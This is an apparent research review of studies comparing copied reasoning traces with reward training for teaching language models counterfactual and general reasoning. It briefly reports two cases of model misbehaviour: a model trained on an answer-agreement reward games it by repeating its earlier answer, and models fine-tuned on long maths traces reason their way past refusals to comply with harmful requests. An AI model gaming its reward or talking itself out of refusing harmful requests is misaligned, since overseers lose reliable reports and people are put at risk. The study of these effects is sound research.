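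But RLVR hardly taught the model to handle loops either. The model's score more than doubled, but it still solved only 8.1% of the puzzles.

On familiar puzzles, the smallest model improved from 5.3% to 44.4% with copying (SFT), but only to 20.2% with reward (RLVR). Reward probably helped less because it can strengthen only responses that the model already produces, and this model seldom produced a right one, whereas copying gave it thousands of examples. Even so, what the model learned from RLVR seems to have been more widely useful, since RLVR did better on all three unfamiliar code sets, including 39.6% against 32.0% on the longer programs.

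### What the models wrote

To find out why the scores differed, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the reasoning traces from 1 to 5 on two qualities. A trace scored high on *planning* if it worked back to the hidden number and then forward with the new input, and high on *execution* if its calculations were correct.

The models trained with SFT planned much worse on unfamiliar puzzles than on familiar ones. Those trained with RLVR had the best planning scores on every set, but made many more calculation errors on programs with loops or three hidden numbers. So RLVR seems to have taught a general approach that the models couldn't always carry out.

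Making the model larger mainly improved execution. Among the Qwen models without extra training, the 7-billion-parameter model had better planning scores than the 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four code sets, and better scores than the 72-billion-parameter model on two. Ordinary training at a larger scale evidently doesn't lead a model to adopt the three-step method, although the model may still get more answers right.

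Vashishtha and colleagues describe three typical failures. In some traces, the model tries every possible hidden value in turn. In others, it concludes that the problem is too complex and assumes a value, such as r = 3. In the rest, it keeps dividing the problem into more cases without resolving them.

Assuming a value is bad reasoning because it ignores the evidence. But trying every value is valid abduction if the model keeps only those that fit the output, and is a natural way to solve the while-loop puzzle above. The judge's instructions gave the lowest planning score to traces that begin this way without using the observed input and output to narrow the search. They recommended a middling score for traces that start with a better plan but fall back on brute force. The planning score therefore partly measures whether a model used the researchers' preferred method. The judge also saw the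 right answers, which may have influenced its ratings.

### How much this says about copying people

The study is good evidence that reward on counterfactual answers can teach something that transfers. It is weaker evidence that copying human reasoning can't.

All the traces came from a single teacher, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Small models may have trouble copying a reasoning model's long, winding deliberations and might learn more from a person's short solution, or less if the person leaves out steps that matter. The study doesn't compare teachers or styles of trace, so it can't separate the effects of copying in general from the effects of copying this teacher.

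The traces were also narrow, since all of them were solutions to if-else puzzles from eight templates. Lampinen and colleagues' agents likewise did poorly on new causal systems when the recordings they learned from had too little variety. Human writing contains many more kinds of counterfactual reasoning. One narrow set of traces can't settle the wider dispute over whether SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises.

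The two methods also involved different amounts of training. The SFT models went through about 5,500 traces twice. The RLVR models generated 576,000 responses over 1,500 steps, with 24 responses to each of 16 puzzles per step. Because the RLVR models trained on their own attempts, they could also learn from mistakes that the teacher's traces might never contain.

Before RLVR, the Qwen models had already learned from huge amounts of text, and even the smallest one solved some of the puzzles. If reward mostly reweights existing kinds of response, the models probably learned from that text to work back to a hidden number. RLVR's success would then depend partly on copying. Testing this would require checking how often the starting models already wrote traces of this kind, and whether the trained models wrote any that the starting models couldn't have.

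The experiment also does not test the usual sequence, in which a model first copies worked examples and then trains with reward. Using both methods might work better than either alone, because in the smallest model copying gave the better start and training with reward transferred better.

Finally, the reward came from an answer key, which human raters in ordinary RLHF don't have. To reward abduction reliably in the while-loop puzzle, a rater would have to work out for herself that r was 9. The RLVR results therefore don't show that raters' preferences would teach the same skill.

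### Feedback on pairs of answers

Some other methods also use counterfactuals in the training signal, but mostly simpler ones. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, on both ordinary and what-if questions about the same situation.

The main puzzle is about sweets at a party. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4, and Bill if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy, or if he gets at least 10 himself. Given the number of sweets each person got, the model has to determine whether Dave is happy, and then whether he would be happy if Anna's mood were reversed. Since the puzzle states all the facts, the model has none to infer by abduction, so the what-if question is interventional rather than counterfactual.

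The two answers together show whether the model understands what caused what. Suppose Anna gets 5 sweets, Bill 7 and Dave 3. Dave is happy, but he wouldn't be if Anna were unhappy, so her happiness is necessary for his. If Dave had 11 sweets, he would be happy whether or not Anna was. A model has to answer both questions correctly to tell these cases apart. Hüyük and colleagues therefore measured how often a model misjudged such relationships, as well as how often it got individual questions wrong.

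They compared three ways of training on both kinds of question:

- In SFT, the model copied answers from a language model that had been told the right outcome.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned to prefer its own right answers to its own wrong ones.
- In *causal consistency feedback*, the model answered both questions together, and DPO favoured pairs of answers that got the causal relationship right.

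The copied answers began with "Yes" or "No", so any reasoning came after the conclusion. In this respect, they are more like explanations people write after reaching an answer than transcripts of people thinking aloud.

Hüyük and colleagues also tested the methods on choosing breast cancer treatments, finding faults in power lines and solving a school maths problem. The table gives the average error rate relative to the untrained model, so 0.5 means half as many errors. An arrow means "causes".

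| Training and test questions | SFT, ordinary questions only | SFT, both kinds | DPO, both kinds | Consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause and effect | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| New cause, same effect | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Train on A→B and B→C, test on A→C | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Train on A→C and A→B, test on B→C | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
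| Train on A→C and B→C, test on A→B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

On familiar relationships, including what-if questions in training mattered more than whether the model learned by copying answers or from preferences. SFT on ordinary questions alone cut errors by 18%, compared with 58% for SFT on both ordinary and what-if questions. This suggests that ordinary human feedback may do little for counterfactual reasoning if few of the prompts that people rate are what-if questions.

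Copying also did well compared with the other methods, which used the model's own answers. Consistency feedback beat both simpler methods only in the last two rows. When the cause stayed the same but the effect was new, every method made the model worse, and consistency feedback doubled its errors. Rewarding coherent causal judgements in one setting therefore doesn't guarantee good judgements in a closely related one. The model may have learned how one effect responds to the cause and wrongly applied this to another.

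### Rewarding a change that undoes itself

An answer key for counterfactual questions is expensive to make. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, tried to do without one by checking whether a model's answers agree with each other. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match, which Lin and colleagues call *double counterfactual consistency*.

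In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which 25 are OLED models. The language model changes the problem so that the shop sells five more smart televisions but the same total, which leaves 20 OLED models. It then reverses the change and gets 25 again. In another example, it calculates how many bouncy balls Sophie bought if she now has 62 toys. It gets 14, then changes the total to 70 and gets 22. But when it tries to undo this change, it also alters the number of stuffed animals and gets 16 instead of 14.

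Lin and colleagues mainly use the check when a model answers questions, without any training. They sample responses until the first and third answers agree, which takes about four attempts on average. They also tried agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning, training a small set of added weights on batches of 64 test questions without access to the right answers.

Both versions substantially improved most models on altered school maths problems, and training did slightly better than sampling. On altered programming problems, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. Neither version improved performance much on the original school maths problems, which Lin and colleagues attribute to models having memorised them.

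Agreement is a weak sign of counterfactual skill because the check doesn't use the second answer, the only one about a changed situation. In the television example, the model worked out the third answer from the original figures, so it would have passed even if its second answer had been wrong. A model could also pass by making the same mistake twice.

Rewarding agreement gives the model an even easier option, which is to copy its first answer, because it can see that answer while writing the third. Lin and colleagues trained one model for longer than usual to see what would go wrong. The model reasoned that the third question called for a random number, then repeated its first answer of 55, which was also wrong. The researchers recommend stopping training early. They also suggest generating the three answers separately, so that the model can't see the first when it writes the third, although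 this requires more computation.

These questions have no hidden facts either, so the method doesn't give a model practice at abduction. It might help a model apply a stated change consistently, but a model that assumed r = 3 at the start of a hidden-number puzzle could assume it again at the end and pass.

### Disturbing a model's reasoning steps

*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactual" in a different sense. The training program checks what the model would have answered if its internal state had been slightly different. The model's training problems are ordinary ones, mostly in maths.

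The motivation is that models can guess the right answer without reasoning soundly. Wang and colleagues sorted traces by whether the reasoning and the final answer were right, then compared the scores that existing reward methods gave them. Traces with sound reasoning but a wrong answer scored about as low as traces that were wrong throughout, while traces with bad reasoning but a right answer scored about as high as good solutions. Even reward models meant to judge individual steps showed this pattern.

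Their method divides each trace into steps and takes the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at the end of each one. It adds a little random noise to these numbers and checks how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. The stability part of the reward is the average, over several samples of noise, of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\lVert q-\tilde q\rVert^2\right),$$

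where q contains the answer probabilities before the noise, $\tilde q$ contains those after it, and τ controls how sensitive the score is. A step that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores 1. The training program adds this to the usual reward for a right answer, so a sound step can earn credit even when the final answer is wrong.

A second part is supposed to stop the model from writing steps that are stable only because they are empty. It divides the squared length of the internal state after noise is added by the squared length before. But the noise is proportional to the length of the original state, so the ratio averages about 1 + α² for every step, where α is the size of the noise relative to that length. It's hard to see how this part could distinguish informative steps from empty ones, but Wang and colleagues still report that removing this part makes the results worse.

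The full method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six maths tests from 68.6% to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% for ordinary GRPO. This gain is useful, but it isn't evidence of better counterfactual reasoning, because none of the tests included counterfactual questions. A step can also be stable but unsound. For example, a step that firmly sets r to a wrong value could be very stable, because a little noise wouldn't change the model's answer.

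### Copying reasoning without the instructions that produced it

A study of implied meaning shows the clearest benefit from copying counterfactual reasoning. Suppose someone asks a dinner guest whether she liked the soup, and she replies that the bread was lovely. If she had liked the soup, she would probably have said so, so her answer suggests that she didn't. The listener infers her unstated opinion by imagining what she would have said if it had been different. This inference resembles abduction, although the final question is about what she meant, not what would have happened.

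Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to make this comparison without using human answers or a stronger teacher. Their largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, wrote 6,000 short problems about implied meaning and kept the 3,000 it judged good enough. It then solved these using a script that included instructions to consider what the speaker would have said with a different intention. It also judged the answers, and 2,759 of the reasoning traces that passed became training data.

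During SFT, the model learned to produce these traces from the problems alone, without the script, so it had to learn to make the comparison without being instructed to. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the original model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. Unlike Vashishtha and colleagues' experiment, this one follows the usual order of copying first and then reward.

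As a control, Park and colleagues repeated the whole process with a script that asked the model to think about context and intention, but not about what else the speaker could have said. The table gives percent accuracy on three tests of implied meaning.

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| General script, SFT only | 83.4 | 83.3 | 73.5 |
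| General script, SFT and reward | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 |
| Counterfactual script, SFT and reward | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 |

The average gain was 5.5 points with the counterfactual script and 3.0 with the general one, so the comparison itself seems to have helped. The difference is modest, and more than half of it comes from MetoQA. The standard errors of the individual scores range from about 1.4 to 3 points, so the smaller gaps on the other two tests could be due to chance. But the counterfactual version also did better on PragMega and MetoQA with a smaller Qwen model, so chance is less likely to explain the whole difference.

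Most of the benefit came from copying the reasoning traces. Across three runs with the counterfactual script, the average gain on these tests was about 4.3 points after SFT and 4.9 after reward training. Reward training was more useful in the general version, where copying the traces had helped less. This pattern differs from the one in the program puzzles, perhaps because the test problems here were closer to the training problems, or because the model was copying its own style of reasoning.

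Humans didn't write the traces, but the traces followed a human pattern of reasoning, using a script that Park and colleagues based on theories of how people understand each other. The model could already follow the script before SFT, presumably because of what it had learned from human text, and SFT made it more likely to reason this way unprompted. The experiment therefore shows that copying can make a model use an ability it already has more regularly, but not that copying can create the ability in a model that lacks it.

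The reward also depended on the accuracy of the model's judgement. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80. That was enough to improve results on problems the model already got right most of the time, but the same approach would probably fail on while-loop puzzles, where a small model can rarely tell whether an answer is right.

On PragMega, answers that missed what the speaker was trying to convey fell from 40 to 22, and answers that took a remark too literally fell from 30 to 15. But the model was no less likely to draw conclusions that the context didn't support. This suggests that it copied the habit of imagining what else a speaker might have said, but didn't get better at checking whether the evidence favoured one explanation over another.

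## When copied reasoning transfers to new kinds of problem

Studies of some reasoning tasks have found that copying can transfer to new kinds of problem about as well as reinforcement learning if the examples are varied and show their working, and if there is enough training. In Vashishtha and colleagues' counterfactual program puzzles, however, copied traces helped little with loops and word problems. That result seems to fit many researchers' belief that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises its training data while reinforcement learning generalises. But the experiment met only some of the conditions for transfer, so its result may not hold for copying in general.

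### Two tasks with changed rules

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes this rule. With a jack, an eight, a five and an ace, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 5 + 1. Under the test rule that sum comes to 25, and a correct answer is (11 + 8 + 5) × 1.

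In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It learns to move using compass directions such as "northeast", then has to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The table shows the percentage of whole card games and of single navigation steps that the model got right under the changed rules.

| Task under the changed rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
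|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets described in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets shown as pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The results were similar when the visual input changed. Training only on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning, but lowered it to 13.7% with SFT.

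Both methods used the same amount of computing power and started from the same checkpoint, which had already been through some SFT, so the experiment compares more copying with reward after copying and doesn't test reward alone. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model on the card game, it never improved, because its rambling answers produced no useful reward. Reinforcement learning also failed when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT, and that model kept using the training rule.

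The reinforcement learning also benefited from an automatic checker, whose comments the model could use to revise its answer. Training improved results under the new card rule by 5.99 points when the model had up to ten checked attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. People who ask a model counterfactual questions usually have no such checker.

Chu and colleagues also trained on examples without long reasoning traces, as Ren, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). Chu and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about what a model can learn by copying a person's or another model's reasoning.

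### Learning a game but ignoring its instructions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models first copied correct answers without any reasoning. The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompts renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the models solved none of the puzzles.

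To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a test in which they told the model to answer in numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the old words. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 93% of these puzzles, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. So it had learned to play Sokoban, but also to ignore the instructions, because they never changed during training. Calling this "memorising" is misleading, since the model could still play the game well.

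The remedy was to vary the prompts. Each training example gave the four moves new random names and explained them, and the card examples used several values for the face cards. Lin and colleagues also tried adding reasoning traces. The table gives percent success for the Qwen model.

| Training | Sokoban, as in training | Moves renamed 1–4 | Larger board, two boxes | Cards, as in training | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11–13 | Five cards |
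|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| Traces | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| Traces, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Brief SFT, then reward | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed moves. But on the rule from the original card experiment, where face cards are worth 11 to 13, varied prompts alone raised success only from 6% to 7%. This result, from Lin and colleagues' own table, contradicts their claim that varied prompts also resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. The face card values never appeared in training, so the model needed reasoning traces to handle the unfamiliar arithmetic as well as the new instruction.

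Copying traces with varied prompts beat reinforcement learning in every column, but the comparison favours copying in some ways. The traces came from another Qwen model that had already trained with reward on the same game, and Lin and colleagues kept only those with right answers, so training with reward had already helped produce the reasoning that the student copied. The reinforcement learning baseline was also sometimes weak. A Llama model trained that way solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles, although it did better than copying on five-card games, at 37% against 23%. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint using the test scores, which somewhat inflates all the results.

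### Harder cases and new structures

A larger Sokoban board is a harder case of a familiar problem. The player needs to plan further ahead, but the rules and method are the same. Likewise, in the puzzles with a hidden number r, a longer if-else program only adds branches to check.

A loop changes the structure of the problem, because r can affect every round. Having three hidden numbers changes the causal structure, because any of them might explain a surprising output. Vashishtha and colleagues make the same distinction, treating program length as a surface feature and causal structure, control logic and subject as fundamental ones.

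In their experiment, the gains from copying roughly follow this distinction. The table shows how many percentage points SFT added to each Qwen model's exact-match score.

| Test programs | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer if-else | +19.2 | +18.0 | +13.5 |
| Three hidden numbers | +13.3 | +10.5 | +5.4 |
| While-loops | +1.6 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

Lin and colleagues' results fit the top row. They show that copied traces can help a model with harder cases of the same kind of problem, such as Sokoban with two boxes. Evidence about bigger changes comes from studies that trained models on maths and tested them on other subjects.

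### When training stops too soon

Ren and colleagues first reproduced a disappointing result. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for one pass over 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning traces from a larger Qwen model. The model improved a great deal at maths, but it gained little on some programming and science tests and got worse at following instructions.

Training then continued for eight passes. On many of the tests outside maths, performance fell at first, then recovered and ended above where it had started. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that copying doesn't transfer. The model's responses also grew much longer early on, when it often explored one unproductive path after another, and later became shorter. It seems to have copied the length of the traces before it learned to use their methods.

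Ren and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a smaller set of traces worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number and size of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples produced better results than one pass through 20,000, including 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Eight passes through all 20,000 raised the score to 63.3%, so variety helped too.

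To find out what was transferring, they changed the copied material. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's percent accuracy on a maths competition (AIME24), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and GPQA-Diamond.

| Copied material | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Maths with long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same solutions without the exploratory thinking | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
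| Short human-written maths solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Countdown with long traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

The Countdown result is the most interesting one for counterfactual reasoning. Countdown is a number game that involves only simple arithmetic, yet copying someone's attempts at it improved the model in science, programming and math. The model must have learned something more general, probably habits such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails.

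A model needs some existing knowledge and skill to benefit from these habits. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM model, which was weaker at reasoning to begin with, improved by less than one point on a standard maths test after copying the Countdown traces. When Ren and colleagues gave the maths traces to Qwen models of four sizes, the largest gained the most. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse, and its responses stayed long. The fine-tuning didn't cover science or programming, but the larger models had presumably learned a lot about both in pretraining. Copying may have helped them use that knowledge better.

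The habits also transferred where they were unwanted. After copying long maths traces, the model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. It reasoned its way into complying, with reasons such as "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of its responses to these requests, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the exploratory thinking. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

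Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using the same questions, starting model and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. But the two methods used different amounts of computation overall, and SFT copied traces from a stronger model, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had to find its own solutions. The researchers don't claim that SFT is better in general.

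### A good copy of an unhelpful trace

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared two teacher models and found that the students that predicted their teacher's words more accurately learned less from imitating it. They had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve the same 500,000 or so maths problems, kept only traces with right answers, and trained four models on each set.

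The students fitted R1's traces far more closely than gpt-oss's. Their *training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is copying, fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on R1's traces, compared with about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. But the students trained on gpt-oss's traces did better on new maths problems. Their average score over five tests was about 5 points higher for three of the models, and 21 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B (50.5% against 29.5%). Neither longer training nor allowing longer answers closed the gap.

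The average loss is misleading because most words in a trace are easy to predict. After training, one student had a loss below 0.1 on about 75% of the tokens in R1's traces, meaning it gave each a probability above 90%. The difficult tokens are words like "perhaps" and "thus", where the reasoning changes direction or reaches a conclusion. R1's traces contained more easy text than gpt-oss's, but the average loss on the difficult tokens was similar, at about 1.5 for R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss.

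R1's traces also jumped between ideas more often, without working any of them out, and the student models picked up this habit. When Li and colleagues removed the traces that branched most often and trained on the rest, average accuracy rose by 3.6 points. This is consistent with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that backtracking is useful. A solver should drop an approach that has failed, but R1 often dropped one before finding out whether it would work.

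A trace's length is a poor guide to its quality. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Guo and colleagues report that models usually learn more from longer traces. But they also cite evidence that traces can be too long, and that the best length increases with the difficulty of the task and decreases with the capability of the model.

Li and colleagues tested only maths problems, so their results show transfer to new problems but leave transfer to new subjects untested. The results also show that two studies of copying can reach different conclusions just because they used different teachers.

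### Giving both methods the same number of attempts

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning gets much more material than SFT when both use the same questions, a setup researchers often use and treat as fair. In the paper's experiment, the model produced eight attempts at each maths question during reinforcement learning, while in SFT it had one correct solution to copy.

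With this unequal arrangement, they found the usual result. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on twelve tests outside maths from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT did about as well in maths but worse outside it. They then gave SFT more to copy, in three stages:

- Matching the number of questions that the model had solved at least once gave SFT about 10,000 traces, which was fewer than before but worked slightly better outside maths.
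- Matching the number of correct attempts gave it about 39,000. Its scores outside maths rose to just below those of reinforcement learning.
- Matching all attempts, including about 98,000 wrong ones, gave it about 138,000. SFT now did as well as reinforcement learning.

The larger sets seem to have helped by including unusual methods. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and student models trained on those sets used rare methods more often and solved more problems with them.

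Traces from a copy of the student already trained with reinforcement learning worked better than traces from a stronger Qwen model. A mixture of the two worked best, and with 138,000 traces, 90% of them from the student's copy, SFT did better than reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes to narrow the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning, in vision-language models, by filtering the training examples.

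Some of the gap outside maths may have little to do with reasoning. The model that copied the stronger Qwen's traces scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get roughly 10%. It probably scored below chance because it often failed to give its answer in the form the test expected. Reinforcement learning may have avoided this by changing the model's behaviour less.

Hou and colleagues' best result also depended on reward, since most of the traces came from a model trained with reward. Lin and colleagues' traces came from such a model too. These studies are good evidence that a model can learn a transferable skill by copying, but they don't show that anyone could have obtained such useful traces without reward.

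### What this suggests about counterfactual skill

None of these studies included questions about what would have happened in a past case, so applying their findings to counterfactual reasoning is an inference. The table compares the conditions that helped copying in other studies with those in Vashishtha and colleagues' SFT experiment.

| Condition | In the program puzzles |
|---|---|
| Traces that show the working | Met |
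| Right answers | Mostly met, at about 89% |
| Varied prompts | Apparently not met, since the code puzzles share one format |
| Varied problems | Partly met, with many programs but only eight templates, all if-else |
| Long training | Doubtful, with two passes through the traces |
| Capable starting model | Doubtful, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| As many attempts as reinforcement learning | Not met, with about 5,500 traces against 576,000 responses |

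The unmet conditions explain some failures better than others. A fixed prompt format may have hurt the models on word problems, which look nothing like the training prompts. But it can't explain the failures on loops, because those test prompts have the same format and task as the other code puzzles.

Model size is also an incomplete explanation. The largest model gained the least on all three unfamiliar sets of programs. If the models had simply been too small to learn from the traces, it should have gained the most, as the largest did in Ren and colleagues' experiments. It may have gained less because it started with higher scores, which left fewer errors that copying could easily fix. Hou and colleagues also got good transfer with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model of the same generation, though they used more traces.

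The short training and the small number of traces are more plausible causes. Two passes may have left the models in the early stage that Ren and colleagues describe, when a student can imitate the form of long reasoning but has not yet learned the method. The traces also covered only if-else programs, so training did little to teach a model to separate the general idea of working back to a hidden number from the particular steps that work for branches.

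The teacher may have made this worse. It had learned from an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1, and a later version produced the branching traces in Li and colleagues' study. The endless case-splitting in some traces from the program puzzles resembles that branching, but Vashishtha and colleagues don't report how often the teacher split cases this way, so the connection is speculative.

Copying good reasoning traces can probably teach a model to solve harder versions of counterfactual problems it has seen. Every Qwen model improved by at least 13 points on longer if-else programs, even under these poor conditions. It is much less certain that the skill would transfer to problems with a new causal structure. The Countdown results offer some hope, because a habit learned in a simple game helped with programming and science. Inferring hidden facts before answering could be a similar habit, which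 a model might apply to loops or accident reports.

But the habit would be of little use without the abilities it relies on, as the reward-trained models' calculation errors on the loop puzzles showed. A model that can't reliably follow a loop forwards won't get far working through it backwards, however it learned to try. More and better traces would therefore help most in models that are already good at the separate steps but seldom combine them.

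## What human reasoning records contain and leave out

People's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to how they think about what might have been. They imagine only some of the alternatives to an event, can describe only part of their thinking, and write down less than they could describe. In experiments on maths and programming, small language models also learned less from people's solutions than from another model's, in several cases even when the other model's answers were wrong.

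### The alternatives people imagine

When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they tend to change the unusual part. In *Norm Theory* (1986), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller described two drivers who each picked up a hitchhiker and were robbed by him. One driver often gave lifts and the other almost never did. Asked which driver would regret it more, 88% of people chose the one who rarely gave lifts. Either driver could have avoided the robbery by driving past, but it is easier to imagine someone doing what he normally does.

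Ruth Byrne describes other regularities in *The Rational Imagination* (2005). When people imagine how things could have turned out differently, they change actions more readily than failures to act, and things someone could control more readily than things nobody could. When several independent events lead to an outcome, they tend to undo the last one. Byrne argues that these habits come from the same processes as ordinary reasoning, so they aren't simply mistakes.

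A model could pick up these habits from human writing, and some would be useful. In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerstenberg points out that an explanation of any event could go back to the Big Bang, but people pick out the few causes that matter for their purposes. Someone who asks why a car crashed wants to hear those few causes. But learning to select causes this way only helps a model choose which alternative to consider. The puzzle with the hidden number r already specifies the change, and the model still has to work out what follows from it.

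Gerstenberg's experiments suggest that people often work out what would have happened by simulating it in their heads. In *Eye-Tracking Causality* (2017), he and his colleagues showed people clips in which ball A hit ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. One group judged whether A had caused the outcome. A second group judged whether B would have gone through the gate if A hadn't been there, and a third judged only where B actually went. The first two groups looked along the path B would have taken without the collision, while the third seldom did. The people judging causes looked there even though their question didn't mention what would have happened otherwise.

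Someone writing about one of these clips would probably say only that A knocked B through the gate, and leave out the path they had imagined.

### What people can put into words

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report their thinking fairly reliably if they say what they are attending to while they work. Reports are less reliable when people speak afterwards or have to explain their reasons, because they may reconstruct their thinking instead of remembering it. People also tend to leave out well-practised steps, since these need little attention.

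Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed how wrong people's explanations of their own choices can be in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 12% chose the pair on the far left, and 40% the pair on the far right. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using general ideas about what makes a good reason, without having observed the real cause.

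The shoppers' mistake was partly about a counterfactual. A shopper who denied that position mattered was claiming that she would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay on the table. Gerstenberg says people make more extreme claims about counterfactuals because no one can prove them wrong, and that they can argue forever about how things would have gone without a war. Training data that includes these arguments will contain many confident conclusions that contradict each other.

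Polished solutions leave out even more. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) notes that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem informally, and often put conclusions before the steps that support them. Models shorten their own work in a similar way. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in models' working but 5.4% of those in the solutions they presented. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that models trained only on the shortest correct paths don't learn to backtrack, so the missing steps matter for copying.

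Think-aloud recordings preserve more of the reasoning process. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected 1,346 of them from people solving 30 problems that required no expertise, such as working out why a friend is slow to answer texts. They also collected 450 traces from 15 language models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 scored every trace for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The table gives some of the average scores, adjusted for length.

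| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 |
| Checking a step | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Working backwards from a goal | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Going back to correct a step | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Awareness of one's own knowledge and limits | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Awareness of the situation | 0.62 | 0.51 |

People may have done more checking than they said aloud, which could explain part of the gaps. They also got many problems wrong. The averages for right and wrong traces imply that GPT-4.1 marked only about 38% of the human traces as right, compared with roughly 80% of the models'. This comparison may favour models, because the reference answers for open-ended problems came from another language model.

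The recordings contain at least one habit worth copying. People usually began diagnosis and case-analysis problems by identifying the relevant facts and constraints, and successful traces from both people and models did the same. Models more often started building a solution immediately. Establishing the facts before answering is close to what abduction requires, although Li and colleagues didn't ask what would have happened in a past case.

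Models don't automatically reproduce the messiness of human thought. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had a model continue what learners said while solving problems, then compared its next step with theirs. The paper's subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

### Whether models make human mistakes

If models simply copied human judgement, they should make the same mistakes as people. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested this on more than 20 models, using questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question described two independent causes of the same effect and asked how likely one of the causes or the effect was, given information about the others.

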